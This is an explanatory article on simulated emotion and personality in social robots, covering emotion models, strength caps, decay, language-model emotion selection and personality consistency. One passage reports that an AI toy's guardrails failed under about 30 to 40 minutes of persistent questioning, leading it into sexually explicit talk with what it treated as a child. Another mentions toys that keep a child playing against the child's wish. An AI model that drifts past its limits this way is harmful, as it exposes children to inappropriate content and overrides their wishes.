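# Simulated Personality and Emotion in Social Robots: Consistency, Limits and Human Override

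## What a simulated personality is, and what it means to control one

A social robot has a body and is built to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze or touch. Many also display emotions and a recognisable character, both produced by software. Buddy, a companion robot, is typical. According to its maker's page, Blue Frog Robotics' *Companion Mode*, Buddy can express 12 emotions, including happy, grumpy, tired and in love, and people can provoke them by cuddling or teasing it. For example, it reacts well when someone strokes its head and badly when someone puts a finger in its eye.

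Suppose a visiting child discovers this and keeps poking Buddy, laughing at its hurt face, until the owner wants the robot to stop reacting that way. She might want to change its current expression, the sulk that lasts for the rest of the afternoon, or its general touchiness. The software represents these separately, and they change at different speeds.

The hurt face shows a *simulated emotion*, an internal state that the robot's software computes and the robot expresses, usually briefly. Breazeal (2003) explains in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* that emotions in Kismet, the robot head she designed in the 1990s, fade within seconds. The sulk is a *mood*, a slower state that affects many reactions in a row. Kismet's mood comes largely from its "drives", internal counters that rise when, for instance, nobody has played with the robot for a while. Touchiness is part of the *simulated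 personality*, the settings that stay fixed or change slowly and give the robot a recognisable pattern of behaviour. Sony's *aibo's personality*, a help page for owners of its robot dog aibo, describes a "clingy" aibo, which seeks people out and does playful tricks, and a "wild" one, which gives them little attention.

None of these terms implies that the robot feels anything. Breazeal puts "emotion" in quotation marks whenever she draws the analogy with animals or humans. Sony is less careful with its customers, telling them in *aibo's desires and emotions* that aibo "has emotions". The MIT professor Sherry Turkle argues the opposite in TRT World's *When a robot dies, are you sad?*, saying that "simulated feeling is never feeling". The word "simulated" does not require so strong a claim here, and most questions of control can be answered without settling it. The owner wants the hurt face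 gone whether or not the robot feels anything, and a designer can only change the display and the computation that produces it. But what people *believe* about the robot does matter. Jonathan Gratch, who studies virtual humans at the University of Southern California, told TRT World that once we feel something has emotion, we also feel that it merits protection from harm.

Psychologists often describe an emotion by its valence (how pleasant it is) and its arousal (how energetic it is). Kismet's software uses both. If someone scolds the robot, the software tags the event with negative valence and low arousal, which tends to produce sorrow. If someone shakes a toy too fast and too close to its face, the valence is again negative but the arousal is very high (−1000 and +1200, on scales that run from −1250 to +1250), and the result is fear. Both events have negative valence, so the software needs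 arousal to distinguish sorrow from fear. Breazeal added a third scale, for approach and withdrawal, because anger and fear are close together on the first two, even though anger should make a robot advance and fear should make it retreat.

Personality needs a different vocabulary, because it describes tendencies over weeks and not reactions over seconds. The usual one is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Designers can convert these into behavioural parameters. In the examples from *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025), a robot high in openness shows more creativity and curiosity, and one high in conscientiousness is more reliable and organised. Products suggest examples for the other traits. The clingy aibo looks extraverted. Poketomo, a palm-sized talking robot from Sharp, was in its first version about as agreeable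 as a robot can get: Tokyo Weekender's *Japan’s Latest AI Companion Robot Refuses To Validate You* (2026) describes owners who grew tired of hearing it validate everything they said. A robot high in neuroticism would be one that takes fright at every bump. (The makers of aibo and Poketomo don't use these labels, and the match is loose.)

### Setting, predicting, limiting and interrupting

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in the functioning of an AI system. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent. The system must be able to show the controller its state, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. aibo meets the first requirement in a limited way, since a phone app shows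 the owner its current personality and changes background colour with its mood.

This definition covers AI systems of every kind, and its two conditions concern the moment of intervention. But most of the time a companion robot reacts to whatever happens without anyone intervening. For a simulated personality, it is therefore more useful to ask four questions: can people *set* the behaviour beforehand, can they *predict* it, does it stay within *limits* when someone provokes the robot, and can someone *interrupt* it once it has started? Buddy's owner could ask for any of these: a less touchy robot, a warning of what a poke will do, a cap on how hurt it can look, or a way to end the display immediately.

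Real products often have one of these properties without the others. The original Furby, a furry talking toy released in 1998, ran on preprogrammed behaviour, yet it had no off switch, and parents could silence it only by removing the batteries, according to Fatherly's *Old Frenemies*. The 2012 generation was little easier to silence. Hasbro's *Furby 2012 FAQs* (2015) suggest leaving the toy alone in a quiet room, putting it to sleep with an app, or unscrewing the base and taking the batteries out. Owners could not directly set its personality either. Every Furby of that generation started out the same and changed with the way people treated it, and Hasbro advised anyone who disliked the result to treat it differently and see what happened. Resetting the hardware with the toy's button did not erase the personality data.

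Hasbro said that buyers would have to keep playing to find out how many personalities the toy had. The toy was deliberately unpredictable to them, although the people who had written its script could predict what it would do.

The 2023 Furby, by contrast, turns off completely after three quick presses on its heart-shaped gem, and Hasbro's *2023 Furby FAQ* also describes a full reset to the factory settings. According to the Robots Guide, it has 600 phrases and no internet connection. The trade-off for this much control over a talking toy is its limited range of speech.

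The GoLabs AI Panda, a toy marketed for children as young as three, has a stop control and few other controls. It was one of seven AI toys that the consumer group PIRG tested for its latest annual toy safety report. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the Panda at first treated the speaker as a child. After 30 to 40 minutes of persistent questioning, its guardrails, the mechanisms that should keep its output within set limits, began to fail, and it ended up in sexually explicit conversation. The testers could switch it off, but switching it back on did not restore the limits, because the Panda has a long-term memory and can resume a conversation even a month later. A younger sibling could therefore pick up the toy in the state an older one had left it in.

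An interruption can also be short-lived for more mundane reasons. Casio's Moflin, a small furry robot that squeaks and wriggles, has a mute setting, a "Deep Sleep Mode" that stops movement and sound, and a power button under a fastener in its fur. According to Casio's *Troubleshooting* page, switching the robot off cancels Deep Sleep Mode, and the robot switches itself back on when it starts charging in its bed.

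Sometimes an owner can change one simulated emotion without affecting the rest. EnergizeLab sells a robot that acts afraid of heights when someone lifts it. The company's *How do I troubleshoot sensor issues with my robot?* (2023) tells owners how to disable this fear in the settings. They may need to, because the robot can get stuck in the fearful state after a fall, or enter it while standing safely on a black table, where its infrared sensor may misread the surface.

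Setting can be expensive, too. An aibo owner can restore the dog to the state in which it arrived, but Sony's *Restoring aibo to the default state (Initialization)* warns that this permanently erases its memories of the owner and everything it learned. An owner who only wanted it to be less clingy loses the lot. (Owners of an early model had no such choice. The handbook, Sony's *Raising AIBO*, told them that the robot "can't be reset like a video game".)

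Some makers of social robots don't want them to be more predictable. Panasonic's Nicobo, a round knitted robot that talks in a sort of baby language, answers or stays silent depending on its "mood". Its project leader, Masuda Yōichirō, says in *The Nicobo Robot Companion* that a device that reacts the same way each time would not seem lifelike. This is a designer's judgement rather than an experimental result, but it is plausible, and it suggests that owners who ask for a perfectly predictable robot may get one that feels less like a companion.

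### Whose control

At least four parties may want some control over a robot's personality: the maker, the owner, the person the robot is talking to, and the operator, who supervises or steers the robot during use (a therapist, carer or technician, for example). In the poking example, the owner and the person the robot is talking to are different people.

Makers usually include an emotional display for a reason. Breazeal designed Kismet's sorrow to evoke sympathy and attention from its caregiver. By that logic, a hurt face that makes Buddy's owner uncomfortable does what it was designed to do. Other makers have tried to settle this conflict in the owner's favour when designing the robot. Ichikawa Erina, who conceived the Moflin, explains in *Adorable, Approachable Androids?* that a robot that simply sought its owner's attention would be tiresome, so hers can resolve its moods alone.

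Operators may want a robot to have negative displays that other people would rather remove. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (2024) proposes that a robot show anger at the first abusive act by a single child, because abuse becomes very hard to stop once more children join in. In a Yale experiment described in IEEE Spectrum's *Can robots keep humans from abusing other robots*, someone called a robot "stupid", shook it and threw it across a table. After each act of abuse, the robot showed a sad face and shut down for 10 seconds, and the researchers watched whether a bystander would step in. An operator whose robot roams a public building would find such displays useful, but the parent of a frightened four-year-old might object to them.

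Conflicts over how a toy should behave vary from one family to the next. Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* reports that PIRG's testers found some AI toys "clingy", because the toy tries to keep the game going when the child wants to leave. The toy's programming then takes precedence over the child's wish. In other homes the child may want a friend and the parent may object. SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children* summarises a survey of 1,004 US parents of children up to age eight. Most did not want an AI toy to act as their child's friend, but nearly one in five did. No single factory setting can suit both groups, which seems to me a decent argument for a parental switch.

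The maker of the Miko robot has since added a way for parents to turn off its chatbot entirely while keeping the preloaded games and stories, KERO reports.

The maker also has a kind of control that no owner has, because it can shut down the servers a robot depends on. Christal White, a Texan, wanted her Jibo robot to be quieter because it kept interrupting her conference calls. She was thinking of moving it to the guest bedroom when the company behind it collapsed. "My heart broke," she told TRT World, after Jibo itself announced that its servers would shut down.

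### From Kismet to language models

Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robotic head about one and a half times the size of an adult's, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s. It has cameras, movable eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears, and a babbling voice. Its goals come from three drives, which are to engage people, to engage toys and occasionally to rest. Hand-written rules recognise events such as a threatening toy and tag them on the scales described above. The emotions then compete until one controls the face (the arithmetic is in the next section). Breazeal set the threshold for showing an emotion lower than the threshold for acting on it, so when someone shakes a toy at Kismet, it looks fearful before it closes its eyes and turns away. This early warning lets the person understand what is happening and back off, so the ordinary way to interrupt Kismet's fear is to put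 the toy down.

Other rule-based emotion models date from the same years, and consumer products with simpler emotional displays also went on sale. On a later AIBO, the face lights shone green for happy, blue for sad and red for angry, according to Sony's *ERS-7 Users Guide*. By some estimates, people have bought more than 40 million Furbies. Hand-written rules are useful for control because an engineer can trace an unwanted expression to the rule that caused it and change that rule.

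Older talking toys delivered scripted lines, but robots that use language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, compose each reply on the spot. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of such robots and describe a shift from rigid, task-specific systems toward ones that adapt to the person and the situation. Sharp's Poketomo runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. After the complaints about its endless validation, Sharp gave the second version, due on sale in Japan in December 2026, a haughty character that starts out dismissive and softens over weeks.

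Designers can now specify a character in a persona prompt, a few lines of written instructions to the model, whereas Breazeal had to tune numbers by hand. But these instructions do not fully determine how the character comes across. In experiments reported in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), the same personality specification produced different perceived Big Five traits depending on the role and speaking style the model was also given. The researchers compare this to people showing different sides of themselves in different social roles, but add that their results do not imply that language models have a personality in the psychological sense.

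## How a robot computes an emotion and how its strength is set

According to Breazeal, Kismet's program keeps a score for each emotion. To calculate it, the program adds the contribution from current events, a fixed bias that makes some emotions easier to trigger than others, and a bonus if the emotion is already active, then subtracts a decay term. The emotion with the highest score controls the face, provided that score exceeds a threshold. An engineer who wants a less fearful Kismet can lower the bias for fear.

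Many other robots replace this contest with a single point that moves along the scales of valence and arousal. ROBIN, a life-sized humanoid in Kaiserslautern, Germany, is a good example to follow from start to finish because its designers published most of the numbers.

### From a wave of the hand to one of 28 words

*Real-time Emotion Appraisal with Circumplex Model for Human-Robot Interaction* (Paplu, Mishra and Berns, 2022) assigns an intensity between 0 and 1 to every gesture, posture and facial expression that ROBIN can recognise. Waving with both hands, for example, has a higher intensity than waving with one. The software then adjusts the intensity for distance. If the person stands as far away as an acquaintance normally would, the software leaves the intensity unchanged. If they come closer, into the "personal zone", it averages the intensity with 1. In the intimate zone, it sets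 the value to 1 whatever the person does. Across a large room, it uses only a quarter of the intensity.

The result becomes the robot's arousal. If nothing changes by the next update, arousal drops by 0.25 and keeps dropping until something changes. The software limits arousal to between −1 and 1.

Valence depends on what the robot is trying to do. ROBIN has a ranked list of motives, with obeying human commands above others such as protecting itself, greeting people, interacting with them and entertaining itself. Only one motive is active at a time, and valence moves step by step towards that motive's level of satisfaction. The same wave from a person can therefore be pleasant when ROBIN is waiting for a greeting and irrelevant at another moment.

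The software now has two numbers, valence and arousal, which it plots as a point, with valence running left to right and arousal running bottom to top. It then measures the angle of the line from the centre to that point. Each of 28 emotion words corresponds to a range of angles. "Happy", for instance, covers 0.5° to 16.35°. The word for the measured angle determines the robot's speech, gestures and facial expressions.

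Suppose that valence is −0.5 and someone makes a gesture of intensity 0.4. From the social zone this gives an arousal of 0.4, an angle of 141° and the word "frustrated". The same gesture from the personal zone gives 0.7, 126° and "annoyed", and from the intimate zone 1.0, 117° and "afraid". If the person then stands perfectly still and valence does not change, arousal falls from 1 to −1 in eight updates. On the way the label runs through annoyed, distressed, frustrated, miserable, sad and depressed, and ends at bored. (In practice, coming that close also activates the self-protection motive, which would change the valence.)

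Valence changes more slowly, and unevenly. While ROBIN is trying to interact with someone, the satisfaction of that motive rises by 0.003 per update if the person faces the robot and falls by 0.02, nearly seven times as much, if they look away. The motive stays active while satisfaction is between −0.8 and 0.9. Starting from zero, satisfaction takes 300 updates of attention to reach the upper threshold, but only 40 updates of inattention to reach the lower one. A person would have to face the robot about 87% of the time to keep satisfaction steady, so it slowly falls if they spend a fifth of the conversation glancing at a phone.

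These settings are easy to adjust, at least in principle. If ROBIN shows offence too quickly, an engineer can change −0.02 to −0.005 and calculate the effect in advance. The designers chose their values by experiment, to keep the interaction natural. About two thirds of the 16 people who tested the robot found its emotional changes realistic, but testers often expected it to switch motives much faster.

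The strength of an emotion is harder to control in ROBIN, because the published rule chooses the emotion word by angle alone. A valence of 0.8 with an arousal of 0.1 gives "happy", and so does a valence of 0.08 with an arousal of 0.01. In the psychological model that ROBIN borrows, points near the centre of the circle are neutral, but ROBIN's rule gives them the same word as points farther out at the same angle. The limits on arousal therefore keep the values within range without making the display any milder.

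ROBIN's testers could check its internal state on a screen after the interaction. *Towards robot affective appraisal linking inner speech and emotion* (Pipitone, Corvaia and Chella, 2026) makes the cause of an emotion easier to follow by having a humanoid robot talk through the situation aloud. The software uses this "inner speech" to score how likely a bad outcome is, how desirable the outcome would be, and whether the robot or someone else could change it. It then computes one of five emotions, this time with an intensity. A listener who disagrees with the emotion can at least hear which judgement led to it.

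### A weight on a spring

Burns and Kuchenbecker (2023), in *A Lasting Impact*, put strength at the centre of their model. They treat valence as the height of an imaginary weight attached to a spring and a damper (a damper resists movement, like the device that stops a door from slamming). The higher the weight, the broader the robot's smile, and below zero the smile becomes a frown. A pleasant touch briefly pushes the weight up and an unpleasant one pushes it down:

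m·y″ + b·y′ + k·(y − L) = F

Here y is the valence, y′ its speed and y″ its acceleration. F is the push from a touch, m the mass, b the damper's strength, k the spring's stiffness, and L the spring's resting height. A push changes the weight's speed first and then its position, so the smile builds up after a stroke and lingers, and a second stroke adds to what is left of the first.

Burns and Kuchenbecker derive three personality settings from this equation. *Disposition* is L, the valence the robot returns to when nobody touches it. The robot returns to a mild smile when L is 30 and to a mild frown when L is −20.

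*Stoicism* is the natural frequency, √(k/m). If the mass stays the same, a higher frequency means a stiffer spring, so the robot reacts less to the same touch and recovers sooner.

*Calmness* is the damping ratio, b/(2√(km)). At exactly 1, valence returns to its resting value as fast as it can without overshooting. Below 1 it overshoots, so when someone stops tickling the robot, its valence rises briefly above neutral before settling. Burns and Kuchenbecker want a little overshoot because a well-supported theory in psychology predicts the same rebound in people and animals. The robot looks erratic when calmness is far below 1 and hardly seems to respond when it is far above 1.

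The paper's example, in which a user strokes the robot three times, five seconds apart, shows how the settings affect an emotion's strength. With a mass of 1, a damping ratio of 1, a resting value of 0 and a push of 30 lasting one second, a single stroke gives the weight a speed of 30 if we treat the push as instantaneous. The weight's height t seconds later is 30·t·e^(−ωt), where ω is 2π times the natural frequency in hertz. The height peaks at 30/(e·ω) when t = 1/ω. At 0.0398 Hz, ω is 0.25, so valence peaks at about 44 four seconds after the stroke. For several strokes, the curves are added together.

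| Natural frequency | Peak after one stroke | Peak after three strokes, 5 seconds apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0632 Hz (most stoic) | 28 | 43 |
| 0.0398 Hz | 44 | 91 |
| 0.0281 Hz (least stoic) | 63 | 151 |

The frequencies come from the paper, but the peaks are calculated here from its equation. Spreading each push over its full second would change the peaks by less than half a point.

Valence is meant to run from −100 to 100, and at 100 the mouth is already a perfect semicircle, but the equation does not cap it there. The least stoic robot passes 100 after the second stroke. At the middle setting, valence reaches 91, and a fifth stroke at the same pace takes it just past 100. If someone strokes the robot without a pause, valence climbs towards F/k, which is 480 at the middle setting and 190 even at the most stoic one.

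A spring stiff enough to have a frequency above about 0.087 Hz would keep valence below 100 under a constant push of 30. But a single stroke would then raise valence only to about 20, so the robot would barely respond to ordinary affection. A stronger push could also still take valence past 100, and Burns and Kuchenbecker suggest making the push depend on how hard the person touches the robot.

The settings also interfere with one another. At the middle frequency, lowering the damping ratio from 1 to 0.5 raises the peak response to a single stroke from 44 to about 66, after which the response dips to −11. Raising the ratio to 2 cuts the peak to 26. An operator who only wanted a livelier robot would get stronger emotions as well. Tuning is a good way to give a robot its character, but the software needs an explicit cap to limit how strong an emotion can get.

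### Caps, decay and display limits

The simplest cap is a line of code that runs after every update and sets valence back to 100 whenever it goes higher. It should also cancel the weight's upward speed, or the weight will keep pressing against the cap. No amount of stroking can then raise valence above 100, but once valence reaches that level, the robot doesn't react to further strokes.

*An Integrative Framework of Time-Varying Affective Robotic Behavior* (Moshkina, 2011) describes TAME, a model that combines traits, attitudes, moods and emotions. TAME uses an S-shaped curve to convert the strength of a stimulus into the strength of an emotion. Weak stimuli have almost no effect, medium ones have a roughly proportional effect, and very strong ones bring the emotion close to an upper bound that it never exceeds.

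In TAME, however, that bound depends on personality. In one of Moshkina's examples, the ceiling for fear can be anywhere from 6 to 10. A robot with a neuroticism score of 94 and a low agreeableness score of 100 gets a ceiling of 9.1, the average of what the two traits would give separately. Somebody who makes the robot more neurotic to give it character also raises the maximum fear it can show, perhaps without noticing. A bad mood also lowers the point at which fear starts. TAME inspired Burns and Kuchenbecker's own model, but they found its equations too complex for other researchers to adopt easily.

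WASABI, an emotion simulation from the same period as TAME, used springs long before Burns and Kuchenbecker did. In *WASABI as a case study of how misattribution of emotion can be modelled computationally*, Becker-Asano and Wachsmuth attach one spring to emotion and a weaker one to mood, so emotions fade sooner than moods. A positive emotion also raises the mood while it lasts. An insult to their virtual character Max, who made small talk with visitors to a computer museum, could therefore make him angry if he was already in a bad mood, but only dampened his spirits if he was in a good one.

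*Emotion Simulation and a Android Andrea in the wild* (Becker-Asano, 2024) gives a formula for limiting each emotional impulse, using a chess game as the example. The program passes its evaluation of the board through a hyperbolic tangent, a curve that flattens out at both ends, and multiplies the result by a constant k. However bad the position, one evaluation cannot produce an impulse larger than k. This prevents a single event from causing an outburst, but it does not limit the total. Impulses of the same valence add up in WASABI (*Overview of the WASABI architecture*), so ten small disappointments can still cause an outburst that one large one cannot.

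Engineers can easily tune WASABI, but its responses are hard to predict. According to Becker-Asano's *WASABI manual*, an engineer can change the spring constants, the mass and the influence of emotion on mood in a control window while the simulation runs. A visitor cannot see Max's mood building up, and Becker-Asano and Wachsmuth describe his responses as "often unpredictable, yet coherent". They regard this as a strength because it adds to the impression of a unique personality, but it may be a drawback for an operator who has to know how a robot will react to the next insult.

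Faster decay shortens an emotion, but it lowers the peak only to the extent that the emotion fades between events. It would help the owner in the poking example, whose Buddy sulks all afternoon, but she would need a cap if she minds how hurt the face looks in the first second. TAME lets an emotion fade even while its cause is still present, which gives some protection against a child who keeps poking, but a new or growing stimulus can still raise the emotion to its ceiling.

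A designer can also limit only what the robot displays and leave the underlying emotion unchanged. The same robot could then be lively in a playroom and subdued on a hospital ward. But the display can stop matching the hidden value. For example, if the least stoic robot in the table has a smile that stops at 100 and a hidden valence that rises to 151, the smile stays at its maximum for the 13 seconds or so that valence is above 100. If someone scolds the robot at the peak, and the scolding lowers valence as strongly as a stroke raises it, the face shows no reaction for about two seconds.

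Scaling the display down avoids the stuck smile. At 60%, the peak of 151 becomes 91 and stays distinguishable from lower values, but a single stroke produces a smile of only 38. Scaling also does not guarantee a mild expression, because a large enough hidden value still produces a strong one. Limiting the face does not limit the robot's other behavior. In TAME, fear also sets how strongly the robot steers away from objects, so a robot with a calm expression could still swerve.

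These methods work best in combination, and an emotion engine from the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) in South Korea combines them. Park, Hwang and colleagues, in *Dynamic Modulation of Emotional Expressions in Social Robots*, built it into a prototype robot with a screen for a face, a speaker and two motors. The engine uses a spring-and-damper equation for each of six emotions and caps the total push on all six at 1. A final step clips the commands for the face, motors and sound to valid ranges. Between events, the robot's memory of how people have treated it fades with a half-life of five minutes.

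The designers control exaggeration with the damping ratio alone. The expression always takes about 0.13 seconds to rise. According to the standard formula for such systems, it overshoots by about 53% before settling at a ratio of 0.2 and does not overshoot at a ratio of 1. The designers showed 22 people every emotion at five levels of exaggeration. Higher levels generally looked livelier. Surprise also looked more natural as exaggeration increased, whereas disgust looked significantly less natural at the highest level than at the middle one. For the other four emotions, the average naturalness rating peaked in the middle, but the differences were not statistically significant. Everyone saw the levels in the same order, which may have encouraged people to rate each one as livelier than the last.

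Some participants thought that restrained movement expressed strong fear or sadness better than exaggerated movement did. A setting that reduces a robot's movement may therefore make its sadness look deeper to some viewers.

The demonstration version of this engine also shows how a cap can miss its target. It condenses touches and facial expressions into one valence score and assigns each emotion a place on that scale: anger at −0.3, disgust at −0.6, sadness at −0.8 and fear at −1. Suppose a cautious designer stops the score from going below −0.5. Fear and sadness all but disappear, disgust weakens, and anger remains available at full strength. A designer who wants less anger has to limit anger itself. (An earlier version, which UNIST announced in 2025, already varied its reaction to repeated taps according to what had happened before, and over 80% of participants called its expressions lifelike.)

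### When a language model picks the emotion

Chinmaya Mishra, one of ROBIN's designers, later used GPT-3.5 to choose a robot's emotions in place of a hand-written model. In *Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models*, Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues (2023) argue that hand-written emotion models take a great deal of labour. Their program sends GPT-3.5 the last two turns of the conversation and a numbered list of options: happy, sad, fear, anger, surprise and neutral. GPT-3.5 returns a single number, and a Furhat robot, a head with a projected face, shows the matching expression.

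In an experiment to test this, 43 people (after exclusions) sorted emotionally charged pictures together with the robot. The robot showed the expression GPT-3.5 had chosen in one game, an opposite expression in another, and no expression in a third. People sorted the pictures best when the expression matched the conversation, so the model's choices were good enough to help. The game with matching expressions was the favorite of 23 people, while 15 preferred the one with no expressions, 3 preferred the one with opposite expressions, and 2 could not decide.

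A list like this makes it easy to control which emotions a robot can show. The list did not include disgust, and a designer who also wants to exclude anger can delete that word without rebalancing any equations. *Enhancing clinical reasoning skills for medical students* describes a similar set-up, in which a language model plays a patient and picks the Furhat's expressions from a predefined set.

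The model in Mishra's experiment returned only a category of emotion, not its strength. The researchers had set every expression to its maximum so that players would notice it, so mild pleasure and delight looked the same. The robot also couldn't build up a mood, because an insult from three turns earlier was no longer in the text the model received. The researchers set the model's randomness to zero to get consistent answers, but there is no rule or step size to inspect when an answer seems wrong. Choosing an emotion usually took up to a second, and sometimes more than two to four seconds. Occasionally the server was overloaded and returned nothing.

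One way to restore control over an emotion's strength is to store the emotion as a number outside the language model. Some of the clearest examples so far are simulated characters without bodies, but a robot that runs on a language model could do the same. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), a study of simulated crowds, the language model outputs a target valence and arousal, and ordinary code moves the character's state only part of the way there, so the emotion cannot jump straight to the target, however extreme it is.

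*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps each character's emotion between −1 and 1, with a half-life of two hours. After ten minutes, about 94% of an emotion is left, compared with 25% in the UNIST engine. The software translates the numbers into an emotion word and a short description, and adds these to the prompt. The characters became much more consistent over time, but one of the models, Grok, became slightly less empathetic, possibly because its own character's state influenced its responses too much. This kind of control is also incomplete, because the code can guarantee that anger never exceeds 0.5, but the language model still determines what a moderately angry character says.

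A robot's software can also generate the words first and compute the emotion afterwards. *Closing the Affective Loop* (2026) estimates a social robot's own emotion from the reply and actions its software has already generated. An operator could use this estimate to monitor the robot, but it comes too late to soften the reply it is based on.

In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) take valence and arousal directly from a language model's hidden states instead of choosing an emotion in a separate step. Hidden states are the numbers the model computes internally while producing each word or part of a word. The valence and arousal values drive a robot face with 29 motors. The face first moves after 0.96 seconds, compared with 9.9 to 93.5 seconds on the same small computer for methods that wait for the finished reply and then label it. The expression can also change in mid-sentence, for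 example from sympathy to encouragement. In silent videos, 20 viewers preferred this to a fixed or scrambled expression in 83.5% of trials.

The system clips valence and arousal to the range from −1 to 1, blends seven preset expressions, and smooths the movement to suit the motors. These limits protect the hardware and keep the face from twitching, but within them the robot immediately shows whatever the readout produces. Liu and colleagues point out that this can be socially inappropriate, since people often soften, delay or suppress what they express. They plan to add an optional stage between the readout and the motors, with a strength limit, a way to hold an expression back, and an off switch.

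## How a personality is specified and kept consistent

Caps and decay rates limit the strength and duration of a single emotion, but an owner knows a robot by how it behaves over many encounters. That behaviour can be consistent in any one of three senses without being consistent in the other two.

*Consistency of reaction* means that similar events produce reactions of the same kind and roughly the same strength when the robot is in the same internal state. If Buddy looks hurt at one poke in the eye, it should not giggle at the next. *Consistency of character* means that the robot's overall pattern of behaviour, including how often it jokes, how easily it takes offence and how much attention it seeks, stays within its intended range over weeks. *Consistency of expression* means that words, voice, face and movement fit together at any moment, so the robot does not grin while offering condolences.

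People quickly notice a lapse in expression. In *PACE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 25 people plan something like an academic conference with Ameca, a humanoid with a very mobile face. When Ameca ran on a generic prompt, users often found it "disconnected" because its face could be wildly enthusiastic whatever the topic. A lapse in character is harder to spot, since each reply may look fine on its own.

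A robot with a consistent personality can still respond differently to the same remark. It may reasonably snap at something it laughed off yesterday if its simulated mood is now bad. Its responses can also vary with the situation. In 1995 the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that much of a person's character lies in stable if-then patterns. For example, someone may be reliably blunt with colleagues and reliably patient with children, a pattern that would be hidden by averaging their behavior across both situations.

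A test of consistency over weeks should compare how often the robot shows a behavior. If a robot jokes in 30% of its greetings, the next greeting may or may not contain a joke, but 50 greetings should contain about 15, and chance alone will rarely take the count below 8 or above 22. If the robot makes 15 jokes in its first 50 greetings and 3 in the 50 greetings of week six, its character has changed.

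### Trait values that steer actions

One way to specify a personality is to write it down as numbers and let the software derive the behaviour. A group at the University of Genoa has done this in unusual detail. In the architecture that Nardelli, Landolfi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a universal concept of artificial personality*, describe, a personality is a vector:

P = w_C·C + w_E·E + w_A·A

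C, E and A stand for conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. Each weight runs from −1 to +1, and 0 is neutral. The group left out openness and neuroticism because earlier research suggested that people can recognise only the other three in a robot.

A small language model, BERT, uses these weights to set how the robot carries out an action. The group fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples of its own). Given the personality and an action, it returns settings such as volume, style of speech, and the size and speed of gestures. On a Kinova robotic arm, high speed is the arm's maximum, middle speed is 75% of that and slow speed is 50%. With an extraverted personality, the arm makes wide, fast gestures. With a disagreeable or careless one, it takes a less direct path because the software adds points off the straight line.

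A planner chooses which action the robot takes. For each trait, it keeps a number called comfort. Ordinary work, such as placing a block on a board, lowers comfort, and does so faster when the trait is stronger. The planner has to keep comfort above a threshold. It can choose a version of the task that suits the character. A careless robot gains comfort by putting the block in the wrong place, and a disagreeable one by taking the human's turn. The planner can also insert an action that doesn't advance the task. An extraverted arm makes a large, visible movement, an introverted one hides its gripper behind itself, and a disagreeable one opens and closes its gripper to tease the person.

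Suppose, for example, that comfort starts at 10 and the threshold is 4. If each action lowers a strongly extraverted robot's comfort by 2 points, it reaches the threshold after three actions. A mildly extraverted robot that loses half a point per action takes twelve. The strongly extraverted robot therefore shows off about four times as often, and it keeps doing so however dull the task is.

In *Designing Empathetic Companions*, Nardelli, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2025) moved the architecture to Navel, a humanoid with an expressive face, and added an emotion generator. GPT-4o chooses the robot's emotion based on the person's words, the person's apparent emotion, whether the robot is comfortable, and a description of how someone with a given trait tends to handle emotions. When the researchers left out the comfort value and the description, GPT-4o mostly chose "neutral". With both included,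 an agreeable Navel responded to fear or disgust with sadness. The chosen emotion goes both to the face and to the model that writes the robot's sentences, which helps keep the robot's expression consistent with its words.

The robot's reactions can be inconsistent because the generator handles only one trait at a time. The software picks that trait at random, with weights that depend on the robot's personality and the user's emotion. For example, an agreeable but careless robot can respond to the same bad news with sympathy one moment and cheerful inattention the next.

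In a test of the result, 28 people each had three five-minute conversations with Navel, 84 in all, and met a different combination of traits each time. They could clearly tell the extravert from the introvert and the agreeable robot from the disagreeable one (p < 0.001 for both). The difference between the conscientious robot and the careless one was less clear (p = 0.027). Agreeableness had the widest effects. People rated the agreeable robot higher on every measure of trust and empathy and enjoyed talking to it more (3.94 against 2.98 on a five-point scale). Of the kinds of trust measured, conscientiousness affected only trust in the robot's capability. The effect of extraversion on enjoyment was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

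The Kinova arm was a harder test because it has no face. It played a simple game three times with each of 48 people, taking turns with them to fill a three-by-three board with Lego blocks. For half of them the arm only moved and made sounds, and for the other half it also spoke. The table gives the average rating of each trait, on a five-point scale, when the researchers set that trait low and when they set it high.

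| Trait | Silent arm: low, high | Speaking arm: low, high |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 2.60, 3.17 | 3.00, 3.94 |
| Agreeableness | 3.00, 3.50 | 1.92, 3.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.83, 4.08 | 2.62, 4.06 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Conscientiousness came across just as well without speech, presumably because a misplaced block is easy to notice, but rudeness came across much better with speech.

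Changing one of the three weights can also affect how people perceive other traits. People rated the disagreeable speaking arm as less emotionally stable than the agreeable one (2.28 against 3.62), and the careless silent arm as less stable than the careful one (3.08 against 3.96). An engineer who wants a slightly rude robot may therefore get one that seems volatile. Nardelli and colleagues report that combining traits did not change how people perceived each one, but with six sessions per combination they could have detected only large effects.

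Both studies used extreme settings and short sessions. They are good evidence that people can recognise these settings from behaviour, but they do not show whether a character would stay consistent for weeks.

### Authored dialogue

A designer can also specify a character by writing its lines, as writers of talking toys have always done, but a robot that chats with the same people every day soon runs out of them. In *Expressing Coherent Personality with Incremental Acquisition of Multimodal Behaviors*, Mota, Paetzel and colleagues at Disney Research tried to solve this by having online workers who never met one another write the lines. The risk was that the robot's tone could change from line to line because each worker imagined the character differently.

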